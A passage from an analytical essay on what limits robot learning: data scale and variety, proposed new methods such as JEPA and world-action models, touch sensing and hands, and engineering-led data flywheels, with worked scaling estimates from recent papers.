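Supporters of the argument can answer that robots lack whatever evolution supplied. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or at most 750 megabytes of information, which is too little to list the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this the "genomic bottleneck" in a 2019 paper, and concluded that evolution must pass on compact rules for wiring a brain that learns quickly. A robot model with 14 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 37 times as much space as the genome. If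 rules that compact can produce a fast-learning brain, someone might be able to discover them.

This counter-reply is good but incomplete, because a useful prior can come from pretraining on data as well as from a clever rule. Toyota's pretrained robot model needed only a third to a fifth of the usual task data, so pretraining did on a small scale what evolution did for the child. Whether the child's prior counts as a missing idea therefore depends on whether pretraining can provide something close enough.

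The premise about cost is the weakest. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 12, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Qwen2.5-72B trained on over 100,000 times as many. In 2019, someone could have argued on these grounds that language models needed a fundamentally new way of learning to become useful, and would have been wrong. Language models still learn far less efficiently than children, but text was cheap enough that this didn't matter. Robot data isn't cheap, so robots may not become useful the same way. Still, children show only that much better learning is possible, which doesn't mean that useful robots require it.

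### LeCun's case for abstract prediction

People who think an idea is missing don't agree on which one. According to *Physical AI*, the field has no consensus even on its core challenges.

LeCun set out one of the most developed proposals in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He thinks an intelligent machine needs to plan using a world model, a program that predicts what will happen next. He also thinks the model shouldn't predict every pixel. A video of a tree in the wind contains thousands of moving leaves, and a model that tries to predict each one wastes capacity on details that are unpredictable and irrelevant.

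His alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises an input. During training, the program hides part of a video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into an embedding, and a second network, the predictor, tries to guess the embedding of the hidden part. The error is

error = | P(E(visible part)) − E′(hidden part) |

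where E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Because the error compares embeddings and not pixels, the encoder can leave out the leaves. There is a danger that it will leave out everything, since an encoder that gives the same numbers for every video makes prediction trivially easy. The slow copy, which the training program doesn't adjust directly, helps to prevent this.

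Meta tested the approach on real robots with V-JEPA 2 in 2025. Its researchers trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how an arm movement would change the embedding. A person gives the system a picture of the goal. The program predicts the results of many possible movements and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It then takes a new image and repeats the process.

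The researchers tried this on robot arms in two laboratories, without collecting any training data there. The arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, an earlier model trained to imitate robot recordings, succeeded in 15% and 10%. These results are impressive for 62 hours of robot data, but the tasks were short, people supplied pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the final one, and the program took about 16 seconds to plan each action. The method also reduced the need for robot data by using a million hours of video, or about 114 years.

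*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested abstract prediction in a more modest role. A VLA proposed eight possible movements, and a world model that predicts embeddings chose among them. Success on sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77%. It rose from 25% to 49% on new variants of familiar objects, but stayed near zero on tasks with new objects or motions. An untrained world model made the VLA worse, so the learned predictions helped. But on unfamiliar tasks, where robots most need help, a good choice makes no difference if all eight proposed movements are bad.

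### World-action models

Jim Fan, who co-leads robotics research at NVIDIA, made a more specific criticism of VLAs in December 2025. He wrote that most parameters of a vision-language model serve language and general knowledge instead of physics, and that training such models to answer questions about pictures teaches them to discard small visual details, which matter a lot for dexterity. He saw no reason to expect bigger vision-language models to make robots better.

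*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, reports a related argument that a VLA learns about physics only from robot actions, while a world-action model learns about it from every frame of video.

Fan is one of the leaders of DreamZero, a world-action model built from a video generator with 14 billion parameters (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*).

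DreamZero predicts future video and actions together. Ye and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction in two:

P(future, actions | past) = P(future | past) × P(actions | past, future)

The first factor predicts what the scene should look like next, given the instruction, and the video generator has already learned much of this from the internet. The second predicts which movements would produce that change, which is usually easier than choosing movements from an instruction alone. After each batch of movements, the program replaces the predicted frames with real camera images, so mistakes in the video don't build up.

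Ye and colleagues report that DreamZero made more than twice the average task progress of leading VLAs on new tasks and in new environments. They also adapted it to a different robot with 30 minutes of recordings. Ten to twenty minutes of video from people or another robot, with no record of the actions, improved its performance on unseen tasks by over 42% in relative terms. If these results are typical, the method greatly reduces the need for robot data. But they come from the developer, and the VLAs had different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much of DreamZero's advantage comes from the method rather than the data.

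Outside evaluators also preferred DreamZero. NVIDIA reports that it had a rating of 1750 on RoboArena in April 2026, compared with 1622 for π0.5. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 68% of comparisons. DreamZero achieved this after training on a single public robot dataset.

The method needs less robot data but more computation. NVIDIA estimates that a DreamZero-style model, including its video pretraining, takes about seven times as much computation to train as a small VLA built from scratch. Two common kinds of world-action model take 590 to 800 milliseconds to produce a batch of movements, which is a long time for a robot trying to catch a sliding plate. π0.5 takes about 190 milliseconds.

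### Memory, causes and built-in physics

Some researchers think the main problem is that robots can't keep learning after training. To teach a VLA one new skill, developers usually have to collect more data, train the whole model again and check that it hasn't got worse at anything else. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) call this the "retraining tax" and object that fixing a small failure, such as dropping an unfamiliar bowl, requires changes throughout the model.

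Their system uses GPT-6 Astra without ever changing the model's parameters. The model analyses a few demonstrations and writes down each step as a reusable skill, with its goal, the conditions in which it applies, a strategy, a test of success and ways to recover from failure. The robot works out the exact grasp and path again in each scene. A separate memory records failures and repairs. The system succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and in 92.4% on LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting, camera position and layout.

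Those scores are excellent, but the system relies on a very large language model and on ready-made tools for measuring distances, avoiding collisions and controlling contact. The scores don't show how much of the success comes from memory. LIBERO is also too easy to reveal much, since ordinary VLAs already score about 97% on it.

Others blame a lack of causal understanding. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has long argued that a system that learns only which things occur together can't work out what would happen if it acted differently. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive by copying a person, in a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's braking in the recordings very well but is useless on the road. More recordings of the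 same kind would only reinforce the mistake.

However, the researchers fixed the problem by letting the model drive or ask an expert, which showed whether the light mattered. So robots may lack data from their own actions rather than a new theory of causation.

Some speakers at the ICRA debate recommended building physics into the controller. An engineer who knows the masses and lengths of a robot arm can calculate the torque needed for a movement, so the robot doesn't have to learn it from examples. But the equations for handling a crumpled shirt would need values for friction and stiffness that nobody has measured.

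### Comparisons with the same data

These proposals are plausible, but testing them directly requires changing the method while keeping the data fixed. Several groups nearly did this in autumn 2026.

In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a VLA a second training goal, predicting an embedding of the scene a few moments later. They tried four ways of connecting this prediction to the robot's actions. The table shows the original model's success rates and the range across the four versions, in per cent.

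| Test | Starting model | Actions only | With future prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four real-robot tasks | Vision-language model | 45.0 | 56.3 to 73.8 |
| Simulation, familiar scenes | Vision-language model | 52.3 | 60.7 to 64.7 |
| Long tasks in familiar scenes | Vision-language model | 30.7 | 47.2 to 57.0 |
| Simulation, altered scenes | Vision-language model | 12.7 | 11.8 to 14.8 |
| Simulation, familiar scenes | π0.5 | 69.1 | 63.6 to 71.7 |
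| Simulation, altered scenes | π0.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 to 49.7 |

The large gains on real robots and long tasks are good evidence that method matters, but they nearly vanish when the starting model is π0.5, which had already trained on a lot of robot data. In altered scenes, π0.5 without future prediction beat the other starting model by 34 points, while the best version of future prediction added only 2 or 3 points to either model. The two starting models also differ in design, so pretraining data may not explain the whole 34 points. Even so, future prediction seems mostly to supply something that a model can also get from more robot data.

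Ma and colleagues also compared prediction targets, which bears on LeCun's objection to predicting pixels. In line with his argument, predicting embeddings from two ordinary image models helped in all four versions, whereas one of the pixel-based targets did badly in altered scenes. But embeddings from V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's model, gave the best result in altered scenes with one of the four versions and fell below the original VLA with another.

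Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, found a less favorable result for future prediction. On familiar simulated tasks, a model trained only to copy actions did best, and every additional training goal made it worse. On LIBERO-Plus, adding video prediction raised success from 77.96% to 81.22%. Most of that gain came on tests with moved cameras, and there was none when the robot's starting position or the layout changed. Success reached 83.15% when two further goals were introduced near the end of training, but using all the goals from the start gave a slightly worse result than copying alone.

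They also tampered with the predicted futures while the robot was working. Adding heavy noise to the predictions changed the robot's actions by less than 1%, but reversing their order cut success in altered scenes by 24 to 32 points. This suggests that the robot uses the predictions as a rough schedule and that their realism matters much less. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments in which leaving video prediction out of training did more harm than skipping it at run time. If this holds, developers may be able to keep much of the benefit while skipping the slow video generation at run time.

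Tang and colleagues ran all their robot trials in simulation. They also checked the result on recordings of real robots, where video prediction reduced the average squared error in guessing the recorded actions by about 9%.

*VioLA* (2026) compared the two families on a real humanoid, using three versions of one system, two built from VLAs and one from a world-action model. All three had the same training data and budget, and the same separate software turned each model's predictions into joint movements.

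| Starting model | Type | Posture and walking | Manipulation | Delay per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | VLA | 30 of 30 | 31 of 35 | 160 ms |
| π0.5 | VLA | 20 of 30 | 16 of 35 | 209 ms |
| DiT4DiT | World-action model | 30 of 30 | 9 of 35 | 249 ms |

The world-action model matched the best VLA at walking but was the worst at handling objects, often because the robot failed to close its thumb around a coat or dropped what it had picked up. This is strong evidence against the idea that any world-action model will beat any VLA. It is weaker evidence about the two families in general, because the comparison included only one world-action model and the starting models had different pretraining. The gap between π0.5 and the world-action model is also smaller than the gap between the two VLAs, and with five attempts per task it could easily be luck.

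Other results favor world-action models. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) reports that one such model, LingBot-VA 2.0, beat π0.5 by 14 percentage points in simulation after both had trained on the same 27,500 demonstrations. But a smaller version of LingBot-VA 2.0 gained about 10 points on one group of tasks just from a better way of compressing the video. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that world-action models often disturbed nearby objects less than VLAs did, although it also relied on simulation and compared models with different training.

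Small design choices matter on real robots too. NVIDIA explains that Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0-FAST share the same underlying model and were trained on the same robot recordings, but π0-FAST represents movements as a sequence of discrete symbols, like words. Hardly anyone would call that change a scientific revolution, yet π0-FAST scored 117 points higher on RoboArena, a gap nearly as large as DreamZero's lead over π0.5.

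The opposite experiment keeps the method fixed and changes the data. *SeeQ* (2026) presents a model that scores a robot's possible actions so that the robot can choose the best one. When the model had not been pretrained on robot data, the robot hung up a shirt in 8 of 24 attempts, slightly fewer than the 10 it managed without scoring. After the model was pretrained on varied robot data, the robot succeeded in 22. The method therefore helped on this task only once it had enough data, which is a problem for both sides of the dispute.

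### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known warning against relying too much on clever ideas. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers had spent decades putting human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision. This helped at first, but in each case simpler methods based on search or learning did better once computers became fast enough, a bitter lesson for researchers, who like to think their own understanding matters.

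This argument is strongest against building physics into robots by hand. It is much weaker against LeCun or Fan, because their models learn from huge amounts of video and contain few rules about how objects behave. In a sense, LeCun and Fan are applying the lesson to a cheaper source of data.

The lesson is also harder to apply to robots than to board games. A Go program can turn computing power into experience by playing millions of games against itself, because the rules provide a perfect simulation. More computing power doesn't by itself give a robot more practice at washing real dishes. Unless simulated or generated experience is good enough, a general method will run short of data however fast computers get, and built-in knowledge will stay useful for longer.

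Sutton doesn't think present methods are sufficient either. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he called language models a dead end because they imitate people and don't learn from the results of their own actions. He wants general methods that learn continually from experience, which implies that present methods lack an idea. Quoting his essay as proof that robots only need more data would therefore be a mistake.

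### When is an idea fundamental?

It's hard to say whether world-action models are a new idea. In 2023, UniPi generated a video of the desired outcome and worked out the robot's movements from it. NVIDIA says the approach took time to succeed because video models were too weak, and UniPi's creators had to train their own. It estimates that this training took about 19 times as much computation as adapting a ready-made video model for DreamZero. The later success needed the idea, the internet video and the computers, so one could credit any of them.

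To avoid this argument over credit, we can call an idea fundamental if robots can reach useful performance at an affordable cost with it but not without it, however much data developers collect by present means. An idea that only makes the same progress cheaper is an ordinary improvement, even if it's clever.

To apply the criterion, researchers would train the old and new methods on at least three amounts of data and calculate how much more data the old method needs to match the new one. The table shows failure rates, in per cent, for three hypothetical methods. The old method and the ordinary improvement both have an exponent of 0.1 in the scaling formula, while the fundamental improvement has an exponent of 0.3. All three have an error floor of zero.

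| Invented method | 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 100,000 hours | Data the old method needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40 | 32 | 25 | |
| Ordinary improvement | 32 | 25 | 20 | 9 times as much at every size |
| Fundamental improvement | 40 | 20 | 10 | The same, then 100 times, then 10,000 times as much |

At 1,000 hours, the ordinary improvement looks promising while the fundamental one looks useless, so a comparison at only one size could lead researchers to abandon the better idea. An improvement equivalent to multiplying the data by a fixed factor could also count as fundamental, but only if the factor were large enough to reduce the recording needed from an impossible amount to a feasible one.

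In language modeling, for example, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that transformers' lead over LSTMs, an older kind of network, widened as the models grew, because LSTMs made poor use of much earlier text. Such cases seem uncommon, since *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* had found no architecture that made the scaling curve steeper.

The same approach gives a rough estimate of how much extra data future prediction is worth. In Ma and colleagues' real-robot tests, the best version cut the failure rate from 55% to about 26%. Assuming no error floor, that improvement is equivalent to having about 12 times as much data if the exponent is 0.3. If the exponent is 0.1, it is equivalent to about 1,700 times as much, because extra data would then help so little. The result could therefore be a useful reduction in the data needed or close to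 a breakthrough, and one measurement isn't enough to determine which.

Ma and colleagues did vary the amount of data in simulation. With half the demonstrations, one version of future prediction succeeded 96.5% of the time on LIBERO, nearly matching the original model's 96.7% with all of them. This only halves the data needed, on a test that leaves little room for improvement, so it can't settle the matter.

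Nie and colleagues propose a more ambitious test of their memory system. They would keep the models and tools fixed, let the robot accumulate experience, and measure at each stage how often it fails on new tasks and how much teaching it still needs. They hypothesize that both will fall along a power law towards a floor.

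## The view that hands, sensors and engineering set the limit

A robot's failure rate can also level off because of its hardware. If its fingers can't sense that a plug has caught on the rim of a socket, recordings made with those fingers won't contain that information, and even a better learning method can't learn it from them. People who favour this explanation over a lack of data or ideas think robots need better hands and sensors, or more of the engineering that turns a working demonstration into a product.

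### Touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks made the best-known case for the importance of touch. Figure and Tesla had said they would train their humanoids largely on video of people using their hands. Video records how fingers move, but not how hard they press or what they feel, and Brooks thinks human dexterity depends on both.

One of his examples comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled in the box, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip.

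This is good evidence that touch makes it faster to handle small objects, but weaker evidence that robots can't manage without it, because the woman did light the match. She could still feel with the rest of her fingers and sense force through her muscles, so losing all feeling would presumably have slowed her further. But she had relied on her fingertips all her life and had no time to practise without them. A robot that never had touch might learn a different technique.

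Brooks also argues that engineers first put the data into a suitable form in all three successes that inspired the data view: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. These successes therefore don't show that a large network can learn almost anything from raw data. Speech systems cut the sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering. Engineers designed image networks to detect the same patterns everywhere in a picture, an idea that came from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text as tokens. Engineers knew what to preserve because people had long been recording and transmitting speech, pictures and writing. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back, so developers don't yet know which measurements a robot needs.

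Brooks may overstate how much structure the engineers had to supply. Many image models now use transformers, which have less built-in structure for handling images than the networks he describes, and they do very well with enough data. Some robot datasets also include more than video. According to IBM, RH20T has force, torque, sound and touch measurements from 110,000 robot sequences. Brooks himself praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records what it touches, while the wearer feels some of the force at the joints.

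Better robot hands may be harder to get than better recordings. The most common robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that move together and apart, which dates from the mid-1960s. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who would rather fund humanoids.

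Brooks also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that teleoperators have no sense of touch and can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them. Judging from videos, Holson guessed that robots trained this way were precise to about 1 to 3 cm. That is enough to fold a towel, which helps explain why laundry was one of the first household tasks that robots learned. But robots beat Holson's Olympic events within months, and turning a key in a lock takes much finer control than 1 cm. His list was therefore a better guide to what is difficult than to what is impossible. Brooks may well still be right about reliability, because robots had only modest success rates on those events.

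### The teleoperation test

When a robot fails at a task, one way to find out whether its body is the problem is to have a person control it. If the person can do the task with the robot's arms and grippers, something other than those parts is the problem.

Every successful teleoperated recording shows that the robot's body can perform the task, and by this test existing grippers can do a lot. Operators have taken credit cards out of wallets and performed surgery without a sense of touch, and they have laced shoes thousands of times with a robot that often fails when it works alone. This counts against Brooks's argument, at least for tasks that people have managed to record.

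The operators' success rates would be more useful, but developers seldom publish them, and they can't be calculated from a dataset that contains only successes. Ai and colleagues came close to measuring them when they compared π0.7 with experienced operators folding T-shirts on unfamiliar robot arms. But they used people's first attempts as the benchmark, so any shortfall in the operators' performance could come from the arms, the controls or lack of practice.

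A simulated experiment in *The Curse of Precision* separates the effect of the body from that of the controller more cleanly. A hand-written program that knew the exact position of every object put a peg into a hole with 5 mm of clearance about 98% of the time. According to the paper's fitted curve, a model that relied on cameras and had learned from 2,000 of the program's successful attempts would succeed only about half the time with the same arm. The arm itself is capable of 98%, so nearly all of the difference comes from seeing and learning.

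Passing the test doesn't prove that the robot is good enough for a job. An operator can pass by taking five minutes to do what a person does by hand in ten seconds, but no customer would pay for that. Operators often watch the robot directly instead of through its cameras, so their success shows that the arms and grippers are adequate but doesn't show whether the cameras are.

An operator's failure is even harder to interpret. An operator who crushes an egg may have failed because the controls gave no sense of force, and a program with access to the robot's force sensors might have done better. This problem matters most for delicate contact, which is also what Brooks cares about most.

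Operators also bring a lifetime of experience with physical objects. The surgeons' success shows that a robot can work without a sense of touch if its controller understands those objects as well as a surgeon does. Today's models lack that understanding, so touch sensors might still be the cheapest way to make the models reliable.

### How much data precision costs

*The Curse of Precision* (Xu and colleagues, July 2026) measures how the need for data grows as a task demands more precision. The researchers used three simulated tasks: putting a square peg into a square hole, stacking two slender blocks, and rolling a ball into a target. They varied each task's tolerance, P, which was the clearance around the peg (4 to 10 mm), half the width of each block's base (4 to 10 mm), or the radius of the ball's target (35 to 200 mm). They trained over 100 models with the same imitation-learning method,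 on datasets of sizes such as 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 demonstrations.

At each tolerance, the failure rate fell roughly as a power of the amount of data, as in the scaling formula, but the exponent depended on the tolerance. For the peg, it was 0.72 with the loosest hole (10 mm) and 0.19 with the tightest (4 mm), so halving the failures took 2.6 times as much data at 10 mm and 38 times as much at 4 mm. With the same robot and method, collecting enough data is therefore practical at 10 mm, while progress at 4 mm seems to require a new idea.

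The researchers then fitted a second curve, for the number of demonstrations N needed to reach a chosen success rate:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

Here m and n are fitted constants and c is the limit. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without bound, and so does the data needed. For the peg, c was 2.35 mm.

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its own figures allow a check. For 50% success with the peg, m is 8.59 and n is 7.62. With 5 mm of clearance this gives

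log N = 8.59 / (5 − 2.35) + 7.62 = 10.86

That is about 1,860 demonstrations if the logarithm is base 2, or about 52,000 if it is natural. The separately fitted failure curve for 5 mm gives about 1,970 in base 2 and 24,000 with natural logarithms. Only base 2 makes the two fits agree closely, and only base 2 gives a number within the range that the researchers used for training.

The table applies the same calculation to other clearances, using the paper's constants for 50% and 90% success.

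| Clearance around the peg | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 6 mm | 1,000 | 39,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |

At a minute each, 29 million demonstrations for one peg and one kind of hole would take about 480,000 hours, nearly as much as Generalist's entire collection. That estimate is a huge extrapolation and shouldn't be taken literally. The jump between the two columns is more believable, since each gain in reliability takes far more demonstrations when the hole is tight.

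Better equipment lowers the limit. When the researchers removed the camera on the robot's wrist, c rose from 2.35 mm to 3.85 mm. The paper doesn't give m and n for this version, but if they stayed the same, 50% success at 5 mm would take about 35,000 demonstrations without the camera, roughly 19 times the approximately 1,900 needed with it. Sensors and data are therefore partly interchangeable, but if the law holds, no number of demonstrations can replace the camera at clearances of 3.85 mm or less.

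Better demonstrations also lowered the limit, even though they came from a less reliable program. The original program paused at the hole to make two small corrections, which is why it succeeded 98% of the time at 5 mm. A second program pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but a model trained on its successes had a limit of 1.27 mm. The original program's corrections had paired similar camera views with different movements, which made its demonstrations harder for a model to imitate.

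These results don't support a purely mechanical explanation. The limit fell to 1.00 mm when only the positions of the objects varied, with their sizes and orientations fixed and the robot unchanged. The ball-rolling model received the state of the simulation directly and didn't have to interpret camera images, yet its limit was still 20.3 mm. It also needed a larger network before more data steadily improved it. The limit describes the whole system, including the robot, the data and the learning method.

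All the experiments took place in simulation, with one training run for each combination of tolerance and data. The researchers scored each run by averaging its three best evaluations, which slightly inflates the scores. They also chose c to make the lines as straight as possible, and the peg curves have only five tolerances each. A near-perfect fit is therefore weak evidence for this particular formula, and another steep curve might fit as well.

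The 2.35 mm figure is not a limit for robots in general, either. Ordinary plugs fit their sockets much more tightly than that, and CATL claims that its humanoids connect battery cables 99% of the time. In the 1970s, engineers at the Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts developed a springy wrist that lets the contact forces push a peg into line with its hole, with no need for demonstrations.

### Engineering first, data later

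Much of the work in robotics begins after a robot first succeeds at a task. Skild AI needed a week to get its model to cook one egg, then two months to make the model do so reliably with different eggs and set-ups. It Can Think's *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* reports that Xiaomi took about four months to raise a robot's success rate at fitting a self-tapping nut from 90.2% to 98%.

Goldberg thinks conventional engineering can shorten this work and close the data gap. He uses "good old-fashioned engineering" to mean software made of separate modules, based on geometry and physics, that engineers can test and replace one at a time. One module might calculate the joint angles that put a gripper in a given place, while another plans a path that avoids collisions. He would combine these modules with learned models to make robots reliable enough to sell, then collect data while they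 work. He accepts Sutton's view that learned systems will eventually beat hand-built ones, but worries that this could take longer than the public and investors are willing to wait.

Goldberg's main example is Ambi Robotics, whose sorting machines run by themselves but drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person then helps. At roughly 500 parcels an hour, three drops would mean a success rate of 99.4%. In four years the machines recorded 22 years of data, as much as five or six machines would produce running non-stop. The data then helped Ambi develop a machine that stacks parcels, a very different task from sorting. He calls this loop a data flywheel, because working robots produce data that improves them and lets them take on related jobs.

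A flywheel could in principle produce an enormous amount of data. At Ambi's average rate, collecting 100,000 years of recordings would take about 18,000 years, but if the fleet doubled every year, it would reach that total in the fifteenth year. These recordings would be of parcel handling, though, and in his MIT talk, *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) made only the modest and probably true claim that Ambi's data closes the gap for "a practical subclass of robot skills".

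Goldberg's plan also offers an answer to the chicken-and-egg problem that Deepak Pathak of Skild AI described to Understanding AI, because engineering can make the first robots useful before they have collected much data. This works for handling parcels, where engineers can write down most of what the job requires, but not for handling a crumpled shirt, so the problem remains for the household robots that most need varied data.

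The two men otherwise agree on much. Pathak also expects whichever company deploys first to win through its data, and robots to reach factories, hotels and hospitals before homes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robots are really advancing because they’re learning to think for themselves*. His co-founder, Abhinav Gupta, told The Next Web (2026) that humanoid hardware is "not deployment ready", which is close to Brooks's position. But Skild AI starts from a broad model trained on human video, simulation, teleoperation and recordings from sensor gloves, while Goldberg starts from a narrow machine that already works.

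It Can Think makes the more damaging objection that deployed robots encounter little that is new. Customers want success rates of 97% to 99.9% or higher, and the easiest way to reach those rates is to make the job narrow and predictable. The recordings then mostly show the robot doing what it can already do. On the figures above, about 497 of the 500 recordings an Ambi machine makes each hour would be successes, and it produces fewer informative failures as it improves. The move from sorting to stacking shows that some of the data is useful for other jobs, but both jobs involve parcels in a warehouse. The evidence would be much stronger if sorting data reduced the number of recordings a robot needs to learn to load a dishwasher.

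Robots in homes keep meeting new situations. When a home robot from Weave Robotics or 1X gets stuck, a person can take over remotely, so the robots can earn money and collect varied data before they work alone. Xue's *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)* proposes selling a service that people perform by remote control from the start, so that customers pay for the data collection.

This is a good answer to the chicken-and-egg problem if customers will accept it. It would also be a stricter version of the teleoperation test, because the operators would have to work quickly and safely enough for someone to buy the service. If they couldn't, even with practice, better models alone might not make it worth buying.

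### Why data from one robot may not suit another

Goldberg's flywheel also requires one robot's data to be useful to the next, which may have a different body. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) call the distance between a model or dataset that many robots can share and its use on one particular robot the embodiment gap. A plan such as "lift the cup" works for nearly any robot with an arm, but a recorded movement works on fewer robots because a hand with a different number of fingers may need a different grip and touch the cup in different places.

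The same command can have different effects on different robots. A command to move the gripper two centimetres forward may make a stiff arm knock over a glass, while an arm that yields on contact only nudges it. An engineer who installs a shared model on a new robot therefore has to match the model's outputs to the robot's controls, calibrate the cameras and arms, and adjust how the robot makes contact. The robot also needs a way to stop safely and recover from mistakes.

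Domae and colleagues sorted 21 groups of methods by what they share between robots and by where most of the remaining work lies. They placed none in the category for safety and recovery, which suggests that researchers have paid more attention to getting robots to succeed than to what happens when they fail. The classification involved a lot of judgement, though. Three researchers did it independently, and all three agreed on where the remaining work lay for only 10 of the 21 groups.

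One response is to build many robots with the same body, so that they can all use the same data. Gupta prefers to train one model on many bodies. In *Skild's Brain Helps Injured Robots Learn To Limp*, he says that a model which works on only one kind of hardware "will never generalize". His example is a robot that broke an ankle during a demonstration and limped to the end, which he credits to training across different bodies. This is only one case, however, and walking is easier to transfer than handling objects. Wessling (2026) reports in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* that Skild AI hasn't yet had time to scale its newer S1 model to humanoids.

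The gap seems to be narrowing, judging by π0.7's T-shirt folding and DreamZero's quick adaptation to a new robot. But such results usually leave out the engineering time, which may differ greatly between two models with the same success rate. Domae and colleagues want researchers to report the engineering work along with the success rate.

If Brooks is right that dexterous robots will need new hands with a sense of touch, the recordings that companies are now making with two-fingered grippers will lose some of their value when those hands arrive, because of the embodiment gap.

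## Whether more data keeps making robots better

If a shortage of data is holding robots back, their success rate should keep rising as developers add recordings without changing the method. So far it has, provided the new recordings differ enough from the old ones. But robots still fail often even with the most data tested, and the tested range is narrow. The most informative experiment on real robots covered only an eightfold increase in data.

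### Variety counts for more than repetition

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues recorded people doing a task with handheld grippers, trained a model on that one task, and tested it on real robots in new places with new objects. They varied the number of places, the number of objects, and the number of demonstrations for each object in each place. According to *Physical AI*, performance improved roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in the training data. Beyond a certain number, extra demonstrations in places already in the training data stopped helping.

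Aiming for variety, four people collected enough recordings in one afternoon to train models for two tasks. The models succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with unfamiliar objects. This is good evidence that variety matters and that a robot can learn a single skill from very little data. Each model learned only one task, so the result doesn't show how much data a robot would need for all the chores in a house.

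A formula that statisticians use for samples that come in clusters gives a rough idea of why repeats lose their value. If n recordings from the same kitchen have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent recordings. With a correlation of 0.1, ten recordings from one kitchen are worth about 5, a hundred are worth 9, and a thousand are worth 10. A hundred recordings spread over ten kitchens are worth 53. The formula is for estimating averages, so it is only an analogy for training a robot, but the cause is similar. Whatever is peculiar to one kitchen turns up in every recording made there.

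Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What to Manipulate*, ran a similar experiment on kinds of object. In their system, a detector draws a box around the object the robot should handle, and the robot's model learns to handle whatever is in the box. The two tasks were throwing away a named piece of rubbish and fetching a named drink. They tried 76 combinations of objects and demonstrations, with between one and 16 kinds of object. Each resulting model then made 480 attempts with 16 new objects in a new place. People scored the attempts without knowing which model was running, and gave credit for finishing part of the task and for speed.

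Training on more kinds of object helped, however many demonstrations the models had. In the rubbish task, using all the demonstrations instead of half made a clear difference with four kinds of object but hardly any with 16. About 50 demonstrations for each of 16 kinds were enough for a score of around 85%. The kind of variety also mattered. Training on many different shapes helped a lot with rubbish but much less with drinks, whose containers are more alike.

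Wu and colleagues then fitted four curves to the shortfall from a perfect score. A power law fitted fairly well, but an exponential curve and a curve with a floor fitted better. They conclude that the gains level off. However, their two best curves have opposite implications for larger datasets. The exponential approaches zero faster than a power law does, while the curve with a floor levels off above zero. Five measurements, at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 kinds of object, are too few to show which is right.

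Variety in robot bodies seems to work the same way. In a 2025 study of walking, summarised in *Physical AI*, Ai and colleagues trained controllers on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies. Adding bodies improved performance on unfamiliar ones much more than adding data for the existing bodies did. The best controller also worked without further training on two real Unitree robots, one with four legs and one with two. Nobody has shown the same for hands, where a new design changes how the robot touches things as well as how it moves.

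Some demonstrations add nothing. CUPID, a method that estimates how much each demonstration contributes to a robot's success, discarded more than two-thirds of the data for a set of simulated tasks, and models trained on the rest matched the best published results. This supports Billard's claim in the 2025 debate that only data which adds new information is worth collecting. Experimenters who add hours of demonstrations without checking their content may therefore measure the quality of the collection rather than the value of more data.

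### What broad pretraining buys

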